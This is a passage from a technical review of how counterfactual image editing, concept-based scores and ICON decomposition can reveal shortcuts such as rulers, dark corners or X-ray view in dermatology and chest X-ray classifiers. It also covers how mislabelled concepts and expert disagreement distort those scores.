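Varshney, Lucieri and colleagues (2024), in *Generating Counterfactual Trajectories with Latent Diffusion Models for Concept Discovery*, applied the first design to skin lesions. Their method, CDCT, examines a classifier that they trained on dermoscopic images from the ISIC collections to recognise eight diagnoses. To turn a naevus into something the classifier calls melanoma, the program works as follows:

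1. It compresses the photograph and adds a moderate amount of noise.
2. Working on a copy, it removes the remaining noise step by step to get a clean preview image.
3. The classifier scores the preview, and the program calculates which small change to the noisy version would raise the melanoma score.
4. It makes that change, removes one step's worth of noise, and goes back to step 2, for ten steps in all.

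On melanoma and naevus test images, the edits changed the classifier's diagnosis every time, compared with 87% of the time for DiME, an earlier diffusion method. But a changed diagnosis is weak evidence that an edit added anything a dermatologist would recognise, because the search optimises each edit against the same classifier that then tests it. The edits also changed every diagnosis when the team used a general-purpose image generator that they had not trained on skin lesions and that could not draw a realistic lesion from a text prompt.

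The edits also change several things at once. To separate these changes, the team collected the intermediate and final images for every training photograph, about 1.86 million in total, and trained a VAE to compress them. They then varied each number in the VAE's code from −3 to 3, rebuilt the images, and ranked the numbers by how much they raised the probability of each diagnosis. Nobody looked at the images to decide what each number controlled until the ranking was done.

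The changes that raised the classifier's probability of melanoma included darkening the lesion and surrounding skin together (in 84% of test cases) and adding dark corners to the image (73%). Reversing the dark-corner change raised the probability of naevus, as did reddening the whole image (84%). Whitening the whole image raised the probability of basal cell carcinoma (80%), and a white patch in the centre of the lesion raised the probability of dermatofibroma, a harmless skin growth (65%).

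These percentages show how often the probability rose by any amount. A change that was equally likely to raise or lower the probability would score 50%, so 65% is a fairly modest result.

The dark corners are a likely shortcut, since they come from the way the picture was taken, and Varshney and colleagues describe them as a known bias in the ISIC images. The white patch matches a scar-like structure that dermatologists already associate with dermatofibroma. The colours are harder to interpret because the dataset averages can't separate a shortcut from a real sign. The skin around naevi had an average red value of 208, compared with 188 around melanomas, so the classifier may have learned a colour cast. But melanomas were also the least red lesions on average, and a melanoma can be dark for biological reasons.

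The large number of colour findings may also partly reflect a technical limit: the VAE lost fine detail when it rebuilt images. Skin diagnosis often depends on fine texture, and if the VAE can't redraw a pigment network, the test is unlikely to reveal that a classifier uses one.

### Giving the changes a name

The same group's next method, CDLC, searches for combinations of changes. Varshney, Lucieri and colleagues, in *Discovering Concept Directions from Diffusion-based Counterfactuals via Latent Clustering*, compress each original and its edited version, subtract one code from the other, and scale the difference to length 1. They then group similar differences, separately for each target diagnosis. The average of a group is a direction, and adding it to the code of a new image should make the same kind of change there:

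new code = old code + α · direction

The number α sets the strength of the change. This approach found directions for melanoma in about 15 minutes on an ordinary processor, while CDCT's search took about 80 minutes on a graphics card. Both first needed more than a day to generate images.

The team named the directions by comparing the altered images with dermoscopic features described in the medical literature. They leave clinical validation to future work, whereas in the DeGrave audit dermatologists judged the generated images. In the supplement to the first version of the paper, Varshney, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) repeated the analysis on the same classifier, with CDCT's VAE in place of the diffusion model's own encoder. This comparison makes it clearer how much the names depend on the tool.

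| Target diagnosis | Name with the diffusion model's encoder | Probability rose | Name with CDCT's encoder | Probability rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | Purplish core pigmentation | 70.5% | Peripheral darkening and border irregularity | 65.6% |
| Basal cell carcinoma | Reddish core with blue-grey dots | 83.6% | Loss of pigment and soft border | 77.5% |
| Benign keratosis | Blotchy pigmentation with irregular texture | 81.1% | Reddish centre with surrounding pigmentation | 70.0% |
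| Dermatofibroma | Central pinkish veil with uneven, stronger pigmentation | 85.4% | Central scar-like area with pink hue | 76.2% |
| Vascular lesion | Central purplish veil | 84.6% | Central redness | 64.5% |
| Squamous cell carcinoma | White structures with irregular vessels | 70.5% | White centre with red surround | 85.6% |

The two versions broadly agree for squamous cell carcinoma. For basal cell carcinoma, one adds blue-grey dots and the other removes pigment. Some of this disagreement may come from which directions the team chose to display, since a diagnosis can have more than one. But clinicians who saw different versions would form different ideas of what the classifier uses. A direction's name can also be doubtful, as when the supplement labels one melanoma direction "border irregularity" but describes it as softening the borders. Irregular borders are a much more familiar warning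 sign than soft ones.

With the diffusion model's encoder, many directions also turned the lesion pink or violet, whatever the target diagnosis. Varshney and colleagues say this could be a tendency of the image generator, a colour correlation that the classifier learned, or a real sign of disease. They suggest repeating the analysis in greyscale to help separate these explanations, but did not do so. They also say they don't treat colour changes alone as concepts, yet four of the six names in the first column include a colour for the centre of the lesion, such as "purplish" or "reddish".

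Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, object more generally that generative methods explain one opaque model with another, so nobody can tell whether a change reflects the classifier or the generator. Their alternative uses no generator. For an image classified as healthy, the program finds the most similar image classified as diseased, along with a minimal set of its pixels sufficient for that classification. It then moves the pixel values in a small rectangle of the healthy image step by step towards those in the set until the classification changes. If it doesn't change, the program tries a larger rectangle. The team tested this on skin-lesion and brain-scan classifiers and report that the edited images stayed closer to the originals than those from generative methods.

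This removes the generator's biases from the result, and every change can be traced to an image that the classifier had already classified as diseased. Kelly and colleagues accept that the images may not look medically plausible, because they want to find where the classifier's prediction changes, not to simulate disease. The method has a drawback for scoring concepts, because the altered patches aren't labelled with concepts and the classifier may be reacting to a kind of patch that no camera would produce.

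### Edits conditioned on a named concept

In the second design, developers train the generator on images and their concept labels, so that the tester can set each concept as an input. The program changes one input, keeps the rest, and regenerates the image. The average change in the classifier's output over many images is an estimate of the causal concept effect. Rahman and colleagues' melanoma generator works this way, with all seven checklist structures as inputs, and they also measured its cross-talk.

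The classifier plays no part in making these edits, so they can't be tuned to its weaknesses to force a change in diagnosis, and a concept it does not use should score close to zero. However, the tester can only examine concepts on the list. A generator with seven checklist inputs could not score the dark corners, which CDCT found without a "dark corner" label.

Conditioned edits also depend much more on the concept labels. If the "atypical network" labels track darkness instead, as in the earlier example, the generator learns to darken lesions when that input is on.

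A text prompt specifies a concept less precisely. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (Xing, Rasal and colleagues, 2026) tested SDXL, a general text-to-image model, on edits that added or removed fluid around the lungs (an effusion). A separate classifier found the intended effusion status in 78% of the edited X-rays, but recognised the patient's original sex in only 68%. With RadEdit, which confines the change to a marked region, it recognised the original sex in 97% but found the intended effusion status in only 57%. RadEdit also needs someone to mark the region, which doesn't work for changes such as age that affect the whole image.

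### Which other things should change?

Some concepts affect others, so changing one and nothing else is not always realistic. For example, the pigment network may also disappear where a mole has faded. If a tester added this fading, called regression, to a lesion but kept a complete network in the faded area, the image would make no medical sense.

A structural causal model sets out such relationships explicitly. It has one equation for each variable, which gives the variable's value from its direct causes plus a noise term for everything else. For their chest X-rays, Xing and colleagues write the image as a function of four named causes and a noise term u:

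image = f(view, sex, age, effusion, u)

Here u stands for everything else about the image, such as the shape of this patient's ribs. Producing a counterfactual takes three steps. In the first, called abduction, the program works backwards from the actual X-ray and its known causes to find u. In the second, called action, it sets the chosen cause to its new value. In the third, called prediction, it runs the equation forwards with the same u. Keeping u fixed should make the result an image of the same patient.

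In one experiment, the causes also affected each other. Age influenced effusion, and effusion influenced the view, because patients with a severe effusion move less easily and are more often X-rayed lying down. When adding an effusion, a tester should let the view change too if the aim is to show how that patient's X-ray would have looked with one. To measure how strongly the classifier responds to fluid, the tester should keep the view fixed, or the score will mix the effect of fluid with that of lying down. Xing and colleagues ran both kinds of edit. Where the model implied a new view, the intended effusion status appeared in 82.7% of images with either kind, but changing the view as well made the edits less realistic and harder to reverse.

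All this assumes that the arrows are right and that no unlisted factor affects both a named cause and the image. The images can't confirm either assumption, and Xing and colleagues say that real data probably violate the second. In dermatology, for example, suppose rulers tend to appear in pictures of lesions with irregular streaks, but the generator has no ruler input. When a tester switches on "irregular streaks", the generator may draw a faint ruler as well. The streaks' score will then include the classifier's response to the ruler, which makes a shortcut look like a real sign of disease.

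### Measuring whether an edit is usable

Nobody has a real photograph of the same patient with one concept changed, so testers can't check an edit against the right answer. They check instead for properties that a correct edit must have. Xing and colleagues use three measures that Monteiro and colleagues developed from the logic of structural causal models, and add realism, which later researchers proposed:

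- Composition: if the program regenerates an image without changing any concept, the result should match the original.
- Effectiveness: after an edit, a separate classifier should find the new value of the target concept and the old values of the others.
- Reversibility: changing a concept and then changing it back should restore the original.
- Realism: a set of edited images should be statistically similar to a set of real ones.

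Composition and reversibility use LPIPS, a distance based on how an image-recognition network responds to two pictures, where 0 means no difference. For realism, the team uses KID, which compares whole sets of images, and lower is better. They compared four generators on chest X-rays from the NIH, including their own, RadCF. The results for edits that switch effusion on or off were:

| Generator | Effusion as intended | Sex preserved | Age error | Composition | Reversibility | KID × 100 |
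|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical VAE | 99.1% | 77.1% | 14.7 years | 0.045 | 0.246 | 12.82 |
| Diffusion model | 33.8% | 97.7% | 5.6 years | 0.032 | 0.058 | 1.61 |
| Flow model on pixels | 49.7% | 97.7% | 5.8 years | 0.011 | 0.034 | 1.24 |
| RadCF, a flow model on compressed images | 65.9% | 96.8% | 5.8 years | 0.017 | 0.039 | 0.83 |

(A flow model is a relative of the diffusion model that follows a smooth path between image and noise, and can run in both directions.)

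The VAE almost always produced the intended effusion status but often damaged the rest of the image. Its effectiveness fell considerably without its developers' final training step, which uses feedback from other classifiers. The other three models preserved the patient's other features well but often failed to change the effusion. Their age errors were close to the age classifier's 5.1-year error on real images, so the edits added little error.

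No single measure is enough, because a program that returned every image unchanged would score perfectly on composition, reversibility and realism. The VAE seems to have done nearly this when it had to change a patient's age. Its reversibility error was 0.000, the best possible, but the edited patients' apparent age was 22.5 years from the target on average.

Failed edits shrink a concept's influence score. Suppose adding an effusion raises a classifier's logit by 1.0, but the edit works in only 40% of images and does nothing in the rest. The average change will then be 0.4. With RadCF, edits that switched the X-ray's view succeeded 99.6% of the time, compared with 65.9% for effusion edits. A classifier equally sensitive to both could therefore appear to rely more on the view, a possible shortcut, than on effusion, a real finding. Influence scores for different concepts are only comparable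 if testers report how often each edit worked.

The success rate depends on which classifier measures it. Xing and colleagues ran six independently trained classifiers on the same RadCF images, and the share in which effusion had flipped ranged from 32.0% to 47.2%. The six agreed closely on which generator was best, so the ranking is much more reliable than any one percentage. They had this many classifiers only for effusion.

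Small, local objects are also hard to edit. On X-rays from a Brazilian hospital, RadCF added or removed support devices, such as tubes and wires, as intended in 72.9% of images. The device labels were so unreliable that the team first discarded the frontal images on which a device classifier was not confident, about a quarter of them. The remaining images were probably the clearer cases, so the success rate could be lower on the full collection.

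Moving a generator to another hospital can introduce distortions. The team trained RadCF on images from Stanford and adapted it to the NIH collection. When they adapted only the part that responds to the named causes, the composition error was 0.092, and RadCF distorted the area around the lungs even when no concept changed. Adapting the encoder and decoder as well reduced the error to 0.015. A tester who skipped this step could mistake the classifier's response to those distortions for the influence of a concept.

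Imperfect edits can still be informative when the effect is large. Xing and colleagues trained ten effusion classifiers on data with an increasingly strong artificial link between view and effusion. Editing the view changed the diagnosis in 11% of images when the training data had no artificial link and in 47% when the link was strongest. Without the 11% baseline, a tester might have taken any change as proof of a shortcut.

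The published quality metrics for the skin-lesion methods CDCT and CDLC cover realism, closeness to the original image and success in changing the classifier's output. They don't show whether other dermoscopic concepts stayed fixed. Checking that would require reliable detectors for those concepts, which usually learn from the same kind of concept labels as the generator. If dark lesions are mislabelled as having an atypical network, the generator will darken the image, the detector will register an atypical network, and the edit will pass the effectiveness test for that concept even though it only changed the darkness.

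## How well do these scores expose shortcuts?

Researchers can avoid faulty concept labels by editing images without any labels and having dermatologists name the changes afterwards. DeGrave, Cai and colleagues did this for five skin-lesion classifiers in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, later published in a journal as *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* (2023).

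### Letting dermatologists name the changes

The five classifiers were DeepDerm, which Daneshjou and colleagues also examined; ModelDerm 2018, an academic network whose later version has European approval; the smartphone apps Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection; and a smaller imitation of the network that won a 2020 melanoma competition.

For each classifier, the team trained one image generator on dermoscopic images and another on ordinary clinical photographs. The generators were part of generative adversarial networks, in which a second network tries to tell generated images from real ones. Training rewarded each generator for images that looked real, that produced the requested output from the classifier, and that it could turn back into the original.

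The generator made a "benign" and a "malignant" version of each photograph, on opposite sides of the classifier's threshold. The dermatologists compared these two versions with each other, so a blur or tint that the generator added to both would not count as a difference.

A generator may also change features that the classifier ignores if they accompany the diagnosis in the training images. To test for this, the team trained a classifier on images without a red dot, then added one to every melanoma image in the generator's training set. In the original version of the technique, the second network compared each edit only with real images that had a similar classifier output. That generator changed the dot as well as the lesion, which would have made the dot look like a shortcut. The team's version compares edits with real images of every kind, and its generator did not change the dot. This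 is a good sign, though a red dot is a much simpler feature than skin texture.

Two dermatologists, each with six years' experience, then examined the pairs separately, in shuffled order and without knowing which version was which. For the first 100 pairs, they typed any differences they noticed. The team merged similar descriptions into a list, and for the remaining pairs the dermatologists could choose from the list or add something new. The final comparison used 100 dermoscopic images and 92 clinical photographs, each edited for all five classifiers.

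| Feature | Direction in the classifiers | Clinical standing |
|---|---|---|
| Darker lesion | Towards melanoma, except in ModelDerm on dermoscopic images | Recognised warning sign |
| Atypical pigment network | Towards melanoma in DeepDerm and both apps, on dermoscopic images | Recognised warning sign |
| Blue-whitish veil | Towards melanoma, most clearly in the competition model | Recognised warning sign |
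| Prominent skin grooves around the lesion | Towards benign in Scanoma and ModelDerm, on dermoscopic images | Not an established sign, but may reflect age or body site |
| Brown spots around the lesion | Depends on the classifier | Not in diagnostic guidelines, but may reflect sun exposure |
| Pinker surrounding skin | Depends on the classifier | Probably lighting or colour balance |
| Darker surrounding skin | Towards melanoma in clinical photographs | Could reflect skin tone, shadow or camera settings |

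The dermatologists noted a darker lesion in more than half the pairs for every classifier, more often than any other feature. This is reassuring because doctors also look at pigment. Features outside the lesion are harder to judge. Sun exposure raises the risk of melanoma, so a classifier that responds to brown spots on the surrounding skin may be using real but indirect evidence. DeGrave and colleagues are much more confident that responding to lighting and colour balance is undesirable.

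Darker surrounding skin was most prominent in the edits for the competition model, which its developers had trained only on images of light skin. The generator may have mixed skin tone with lighting, so the edits can't show which one mattered. If the model responds to skin tone, patients with darker skin will tend to get higher melanoma scores. A response to lighting could also affect these patients more, because cameras often reproduce dark skin poorly.

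The numbers behind the table measure how often the dermatologists noticed a feature rather than how much it changed the output, so a subtle change with a large effect could score low. The team checked pinkness directly by shifting the colours of 20,260 dermoscopic images mathematically, without a generator. Making the images pinker moved DeepDerm's output towards benign and Scanoma's towards malignant, as the edited pairs had suggested. The dermatologists had noted pinkness most often for the competition model, in 42% of pairs, but DeepDerm had the largest average change in output, a fall of 0.17. The audit therefore seems to give the direction of an effect more reliably than its size. The team could not repeat this check for most other features because they had no reliable way to change, for example, only the pigment network.

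Two of Scanoma's false alarms show how naming the features behind an error can help distinguish a shortcut from a real but misleading sign. In one, the edits pointed to an atypical network and dark pigment in a benign lesion. The dermatologists on the team said they would have taken a biopsy too, so the classifier seems to have responded to real signs of concern. In the other, it responded partly to the lack of prominent grooves in the surrounding skin, which looks more like a shortcut.

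Scanoma also agreed most closely with the dermatologists about which version of a lesion looked more malignant, but other classifiers diagnosed more accurately. Agreement with doctors about the edits is therefore a poor substitute for measuring accuracy.

### Removing one suspected artefact

A tester who suspects a particular artefact can test for it more directly. *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (DeGrave, 2024) describes earlier findings that pneumothorax classifiers relied on chest drains. Doctors insert a drain after diagnosing the condition, so such a classifier partly detects patients who are already being treated. It may do much worse on the untreated patients for whom a warning would be useful.

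*Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (Weng, Pegios and colleagues, 2023) describes using a diffusion model to add and remove chest drains, cardiac pacemakers and the rulers in skin-lesion images. A separate network that detects the artefact steers the edits, and the diagnostic classifier under test plays no part in them.

To protect the rest of the image, the program creates a mask as it goes:

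1. About halfway through removing the noise, when its preview of the finished image is sharp enough, it compares the preview with the original, pixel by pixel.
2. It marks the places where the two differ by more than a threshold, and enlarges the marked areas slightly.
3. It keeps the edit inside those areas and restores the original everywhere else.
4. It repeats this at every remaining step, so the mask can change as the edit develops.

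In symbols, with M equal to 1 inside the marked areas and 0 outside:

new preview = M · edited preview + (1 − M) · original

Unlike RadEdit, this method doesn't require anyone to draw the region by hand. In the pacemaker images, the mask reduced the average pixel change from 0.108 to 0.090, while the edits changed the pacemaker detector's output by about as much as they did without it. But the mask limits only where the image changes, so the program could still redraw part of the heart inside a marked area. To make this less likely, the team trained the artefact detectors only on images of diseased patients, so that the pacemaker detector would not learn to respond to signs of heart disease.

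They then trained diagnostic classifiers with a known degree of temptation. For each artefact there were three training sets, in which 100%, 75% or 50% of the diseased images showed it. The 50% set was balanced, so the artefact did not help with the diagnosis. The main score is the mean absolute shift, the average size of the change in the predicted probability when the artefact is added or removed:

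mean absolute shift = (1/N) · Σ |f(original) − f(edited)|

The table also gives the average change in the probability of disease, separately for removing and adding the artefact. A minus sign means the probability fell.

| Artefact and diagnosis | Diseased training images with artefact | AUC, test set with the same link | AUC, balanced test set | Mean absolute shift | Change on removal | Change on addition |
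|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pacemaker, enlarged heart | 100% | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.36 | −0.40 | +0.26 |
| | 75% | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.15 | −0.14 | +0.03 |
| | 50% | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.12 | +0.01 | +0.02 |
| Chest drain, pneumothorax | 100% | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.13 | −0.04 | +0.22 |
| | 75% | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.07 | −0.01 | +0.10 |
| | 50% | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.03 | +0.01 | +0.02 |
| Ruler, malignant lesion | 100% | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.19 | −0.15 | +0.20 |
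| | 75% | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.10 | −0.01 | +0.09 |
| | 50% | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.09 | +0.04 | +0.03 |

The AUC columns provide an independent check. The first pacemaker classifier had a nearly perfect AUC on images with the same link as its training set, but did little better than chance on the balanced images. For all three artefacts, the mean absolute shift was largest where this drop in AUC was largest. Weng and colleagues point out that the drop alone can't show which feature caused it. If most patients with pacemakers also have a text marker on their X-ray, either could be responsible, but an edit that removes only the pacemaker can separate their effects.

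Weak reliance was much harder to detect. The balanced pacemaker classifier still had a mean absolute shift of 0.12, although its average change was close to zero whether the edit added or removed a pacemaker. The edits must have raised some predictions and lowered others, perhaps because of small flaws in the edited images. With rulers, the main score hardly distinguished the 75% classifier (0.10) from the balanced one (0.09). The average change on adding a ruler separated them better, at +0.09 for the 75% classifier and +0.03 for the balanced one. A hospital testing a commercial product won't have a balanced version to compare it with, so it could easily mistake a shift of 0.10 for a shortcut, or dismiss a real shortcut as noise.

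The effect also depended on whether the edit added or removed a drain. In the most biased drain classifier, adding a drain raised the probability of pneumothorax by 0.22, but removing one lowered it by only 0.04, possibly because the classifier could still detect traces of the removed drains. Weng and colleagues suggest that removal is often the more useful edit in medicine, but a tester who only removed drains would have barely detected this very strong shortcut.

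Mislabelled concepts may also have affected the drain results. The healthy images had no drain labels, so the team trained a network on 3,543 annotated images and used its most confident predictions as labels for the rest. If some of these predicted labels were wrong, the training sets contained a weaker link than intended, and some edits added a drain to an image that already had one.

### Changing the view of a chest X-ray

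A mask is little help when the suspected shortcut affects the whole image, as the view of a chest X-ray does. Xing and colleagues tested this case with the ten effusion classifiers described earlier. Editing the view changed the diagnosis in 11% of images when the link between view and effusion was weakest, and in 47% when it was strongest.

That percentage is the change rate:

change rate = images whose predicted diagnosis changes after the edit / all edited images

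The change rate counts only predictions that cross the threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, a move from 0.49 to 0.51 counts, but a move from 0.55 to 0.95 does not. This makes the rate a practical measure of how often the diagnosis would have been different, but it can miss large movements that the mean absolute shift would include.

The team built the link between posture and effusion into the data by choosing which patients to include. At the strongest level, 81% of the training images of standing patients showed an effusion, compared with 0.6% of those of patients lying down. In hospitals, effusions tend to be more common in patients imaged lying down, so a classifier that learned this link would be wrong about many of the sickest patients.

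Ordinary testing gave little sign of the shortcut. The AUC stayed between 0.72 and 0.84 for all ten classifiers, while the change rate rose with the strength of the link (rank correlation 0.94). When a test set contains the same link as the training set, using the link raises a classifier's score. An unbiased test set would reveal the problem, but a hospital may not have one, and editing the view does not require one.

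The 11% baseline does not measure faulty edits alone, because the classifier could still have learned something from the view. Even at the weakest level, 17.9% of the images taken standing showed an effusion, compared with 9.9% of those taken lying down. To see how easily predictions changed for unrelated reasons, the team also scored the images after mirror flips, slight distortions and colour changes, none of which alter the view.

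They then tried to reduce the reliance by adding counterfactuals to the training data, so that the classifier trained on the same patients in both views. This lowered the change rate from 0.593 to 0.115 when view and diagnosis were most strongly linked. They also tried duplicating images from the rare combinations of view and diagnosis, and making random changes such as crops and rotations. Neither method kept the change rate near its unbiased level at every strength of the link, even with the same number of training images.

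The drop is large, but the same generator made both the extra training images and the test edits. The classifier may have learned to ignore the view in general, or it may have partly learned to ignore the way this generator changes the view. Its accuracy on real images with no link between view and effusion would help show which.

The untreated rate in this experiment was also higher than the 47% in the audit, although the link had the same nominal strength in both. Change rates are therefore safer for comparing classifiers within one experiment than for measuring how much a classifier relies on something in absolute terms.

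### When a concept is present but not used

A classifier can encode information about a ruler without using it for the diagnosis. Its early layers detect edges and shapes of every kind, so they will probably respond to the ruler's markings. The classifier uses this information only if it affects the output.

Many audits measure only whether a concept is encoded, often with a linear probe, a simple model that predicts the concept from a layer's activations. Correlations in the audit data can make the probe's accuracy misleading. Suppose an audit set contains 100 melanomas, 94 of them with a ruler, and 100 naevi without one. Even if the classifier does not encode rulers, a probe could predict "ruler" for every image that the classifier identifies as melanoma. If the classifier identified every lesion correctly, the probe would be right for 194 of the 200 images (97%), and the ruler would look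 important.

In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) try to avoid such false alarms without editing images. Their observational attribution method, ICON, analyses all the listed concepts and the diagnosis together and estimates how much of the variance in a layer's activations across images each explains.

ICON first finds the combination of concepts and the combination of activations that vary together most strongly. It removes that shared pattern and repeats the process until little remains. Within each pattern, it adds the concepts one at a time, starting with the strongest, and attributes to each only the variance that earlier ones have not explained.

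Suppose the diagnosis alone explains 30% of the variance in a pattern, the ruler alone explains 20%, and the two together explain 32%. ICON attributes 30% to the diagnosis and only the additional 2% to the ruler, leaving 68% unexplained.

The team tested this on ISIC 2019, a public collection of dermoscopic images. They trained ten classifiers, each with an artificial microscope lens added to a different share of the melanoma images, from 0% to 90%. They audited all ten with the same test images, in which 10% of the melanomas had this artefact. The artefact's importance at the output rose from about 0% in the classifier trained without it to 43% in the classifier trained with the largest share. These percentages are shares of the importance that ICON assigned to the listed concepts and diagnoses, not of all the variance in the output.

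Next, they audited the clean classifier on test sets in which the microscope lens was increasingly common among melanomas, raising the correlation from 0.30 to 0.94. The classifier had never seen the artefact in training, so the correct score was zero. ICON scored it below 1% in the last two layers on every test set. The linear probe's score rose with the correlation and reached 12%, and two kinds of CAV also gave the artefact substantial importance.

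A test with timestamps gave a similar result. The team used a classifier that had learned the microscope shortcut, and added timestamps to many of the audit images that showed a microscope lens. The classifier had never seen a timestamp in training, and ICON again scored the timestamp below 1%. One type of CAV scored it at about 9%, and the other type's score ranged from 0.5% to 11% across audit sets.

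Comparing successive layers helps distinguish a concept the classifier uses from one it only encodes. The microscope lens artefact was present in the early layers of both the clean classifier and one trained with the artefact in 40% of melanomas, so testing only an early layer would have found it in both. In the clean classifier it had disappeared by four layers before the output, while in the other it kept a large share through to the output.

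The artefact labels in these experiments were exact because the team inserted the artefacts themselves. With real rulers or pigment networks, labelling errors would affect ICON's scores as well.

Rane and colleagues also applied ICON to a network that predicted binge drinking from brain scans with 60.0% accuracy. ICON attributed the network's output mainly to the person's sex. When the team retrained the network on a sample in which sex and binge drinking were unrelated, accuracy fell to 53.3%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. This supports ICON's result, although the new sample was smaller, which may account for part of the fall.

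ICON is much less prone to false alarms than probes, but its rule for shared variance can hide a shortcut. If nearly every melanoma in the audit set has a ruler, the diagnosis and the ruler explain almost the same variance, and ICON assigns most of it to whichever is stronger. A classifier that depends heavily on rulers could then appear to depend on the diagnosis. Editing the ruler would separate their effects, provided the edit worked. Rane and colleagues recommend using other tests to confirm the shortcuts ICON flags as suspect, because the method is only observational.

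ICON avoids the flaws of image generators and needs only a few hundred annotated images, but unlike an editing test, it needs access to the network's internal activations.

### Shortcuts that nobody has named

A concept missing from the list can't get a score. CCE could identify dark skin and side views because Abid and colleagues had included both among its concepts. If their list had contained only clinical signs, CCE could only have explained the same mistakes in terms of those signs.

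An open-ended search, such as CDCT or the DeGrave audit, reduces this problem. Google Research's *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* describes a framework that also trains an image generator for an existing classifier. Google Research applied it to classifiers of eye photographs and chest X-rays, including one that predicts a patient's race.

All these searches still depend on people recognising what changed. DeGrave notes that networks can predict a patient's sex from photographs of the retina, which is difficult for doctors, and race from several kinds of radiological image. Researchers have only partly explained how networks predict sex and have found no clear basis for their predictions of race. If a diagnostic classifier used the same information, a dermatologist or radiologist might see nothing worth noting in an edited pair. The searches can also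 miss rare features. The DeGrave audit reveals little about objects such as patches because they seldom appeared in its images.

ICON's unexplained share is the proportion of the variance in a model's output that neither the listed concepts nor the outcome explains. A large share suggests that the list may be incomplete, so the measure is a partial check for unlisted shortcuts. In a network that estimated people's age from brain scans, age explained about 77% of the variance, the other listed concepts together explained less than 1%, and about 22% remained unexplained.

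That 22% could come from something other than a shortcut. Rane and colleagues say it reflects both concepts missing from the list and listed concepts that the network represents non-linearly, which ICON can't fully detect. The network's predictions were also off by 2.89 years on average, and any error unrelated to the listed concepts adds to the unexplained share.

A small unexplained share doesn't rule out shortcuts either. If an unlisted shortcut closely tracks the diagnosis in the audit images, ICON will attribute its variance to the diagnosis. For example, if a ruler appears beside every melanoma but rulers aren't on the audit's list, they would add almost nothing to the unexplained share.

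## Can these scores find mislabelled concepts?

Wrong labels for a concept on the audit's list can make its influence score too small or too large, or reverse its sign, so an odd score is a reason to recheck the labels. But an odd score is only weak evidence of label errors. No published study seems to have measured how well influence scores identify these errors, and the closest evidence, from a test of other automatic checks, is discouraging.

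### How wrong labels change a score

Suppose 40 of 100 images show a sign that adds 2 to a classifier's logit, and the images are otherwise alike. With perfect labels, images with the sign score 2 logits higher than the rest. Now suppose the annotators miss half of the signs at random:

- All 20 images labelled "present" show the sign, so it adds 2 logits on average.
- Of the 80 images labelled "absent", 20 show it too, so it adds 20 × 2 / 80 = 0.5 on average.

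The labelled contrast falls to 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, although the classifier has not changed. As long as the errors are unrelated to anything else that affects the output, the general rule is:

labelled contrast = true effect × (share of "present" images that show the sign − share of "absent" images that show it)

In the example, this is 2 × (1 − 0.25) = 1.5.

For a rare concept, wrongly applied labels reduce the contrast much more than missing labels do. In the skin-cancer data that Rane and colleagues used, 260 of 25,331 images have a ruler label. If 130 of those labels were wrong, only 0.5% of the collection would be mislabelled, but the contrast would fall by half. If the annotators had instead missed rulers in 130 other images, it would fall by about 0.5%.

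This contrast comes from unedited images, but label errors can shrink counterfactual scores in the same way. In the first set of labels, a quarter of the "absent" images show the sign, so a generator trained on them would draw it in about a quarter of the images it makes with the concept switched off. Switching the concept on would then change only the other three quarters, and the average effect would again be 1.5. Concept bottlenecks and CAVs also learn from labels, though their scores need not shrink by the same amount. Edits that need no concept labels, such as drawing real ink on skin, avoid the problem.

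Annotators are also more likely to miss faint signs than obvious ones. Suppose 20 obvious signs add 3 logits each and 20 faint ones add 1, so the average effect is still 2. If the annotators miss every faint sign, the contrast becomes 3 − 20 × 1 / 80 = 2.75, so the errors raise the score.

Labels that partly track something else can inflate a score further. Suppose 20 of 100 lesion images show a blue-whitish veil, which adds 0.5 logits, and 25 include a ruler, which adds 2. Rulers are equally common with and without a veil, so correct labels give a contrast of 0.5. But a model produces the labels, and it marks "veil" on all 20 images with a veil and on the 20 other images with a ruler. The 40 images labelled "veil" contain 20 veils and 25 rulers, which add (20 × 0.5 + 25 × 2) / 40 = 1.5 logits on average. The other 60 images contain neither, so the veil's score is 1.5, three times what correct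 labels give.

The score is 1.5 in both examples, although the first concept is a strong sign that annotators often missed and the second is a weak sign whose labels partly track a shortcut. In the second example, the classifier has a shortcut and the concept is mislabelled, but the tester sees only that the veil, an accepted sign of melanoma, strongly influences the classifier.

Park, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, found that even moderate label noise made concept bottleneck models less accurate, harder to interpret and less responsive to corrections of their concepts. A small group of susceptible concepts accounted for most of the lost performance. If noise affects influence scores as unevenly, it could change which concept ranks first as well as making all the scores smaller.

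*Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* (2025) offers a partial remedy, a training method based on preference optimization. In experiments that flipped each training label with a probability of between 10% and 40%, this method often preserved concept AUC significantly better than the standard one. Random flips are a fairly easy case, however, because, unlike labels that track rulers, they give a model no consistent pattern to learn.

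### How often experts disagree

Agreement between experts gives a rough idea of how common label errors are. Researchers usually correct it for chance with a statistic called kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

*Concordance analysis of dermoscopic features between five observers* (Rodríguez-Lomba, Lozano-Masdemont and colleagues, 2022) compared five doctors' readings of 200 dermoscopic images from one hospital. Most kappas were between 0.3 and 0.5, with a high of 0.55 for shiny white streaks and a low of 0.05 for structureless brown areas.

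Liopyris, Navarrete-Dechent and colleagues, in *Expert Agreement on the Presence and Spatial Localization of Melanocytic Features*, set an easier task. Experts submitted clear examples of 31 features. A panel of 20 experts then assessed 248 of these images, with five readers per image. The table compares the two studies on features similar to those in the seven-point checklist.

| Feature | Kappa, hospital images | Raw agreement, clear examples | Kappa, clear examples | Gwet's AC, clear examples |
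|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atypical pigment network | 0.42 | 70% | −0.06 | 0.58 |
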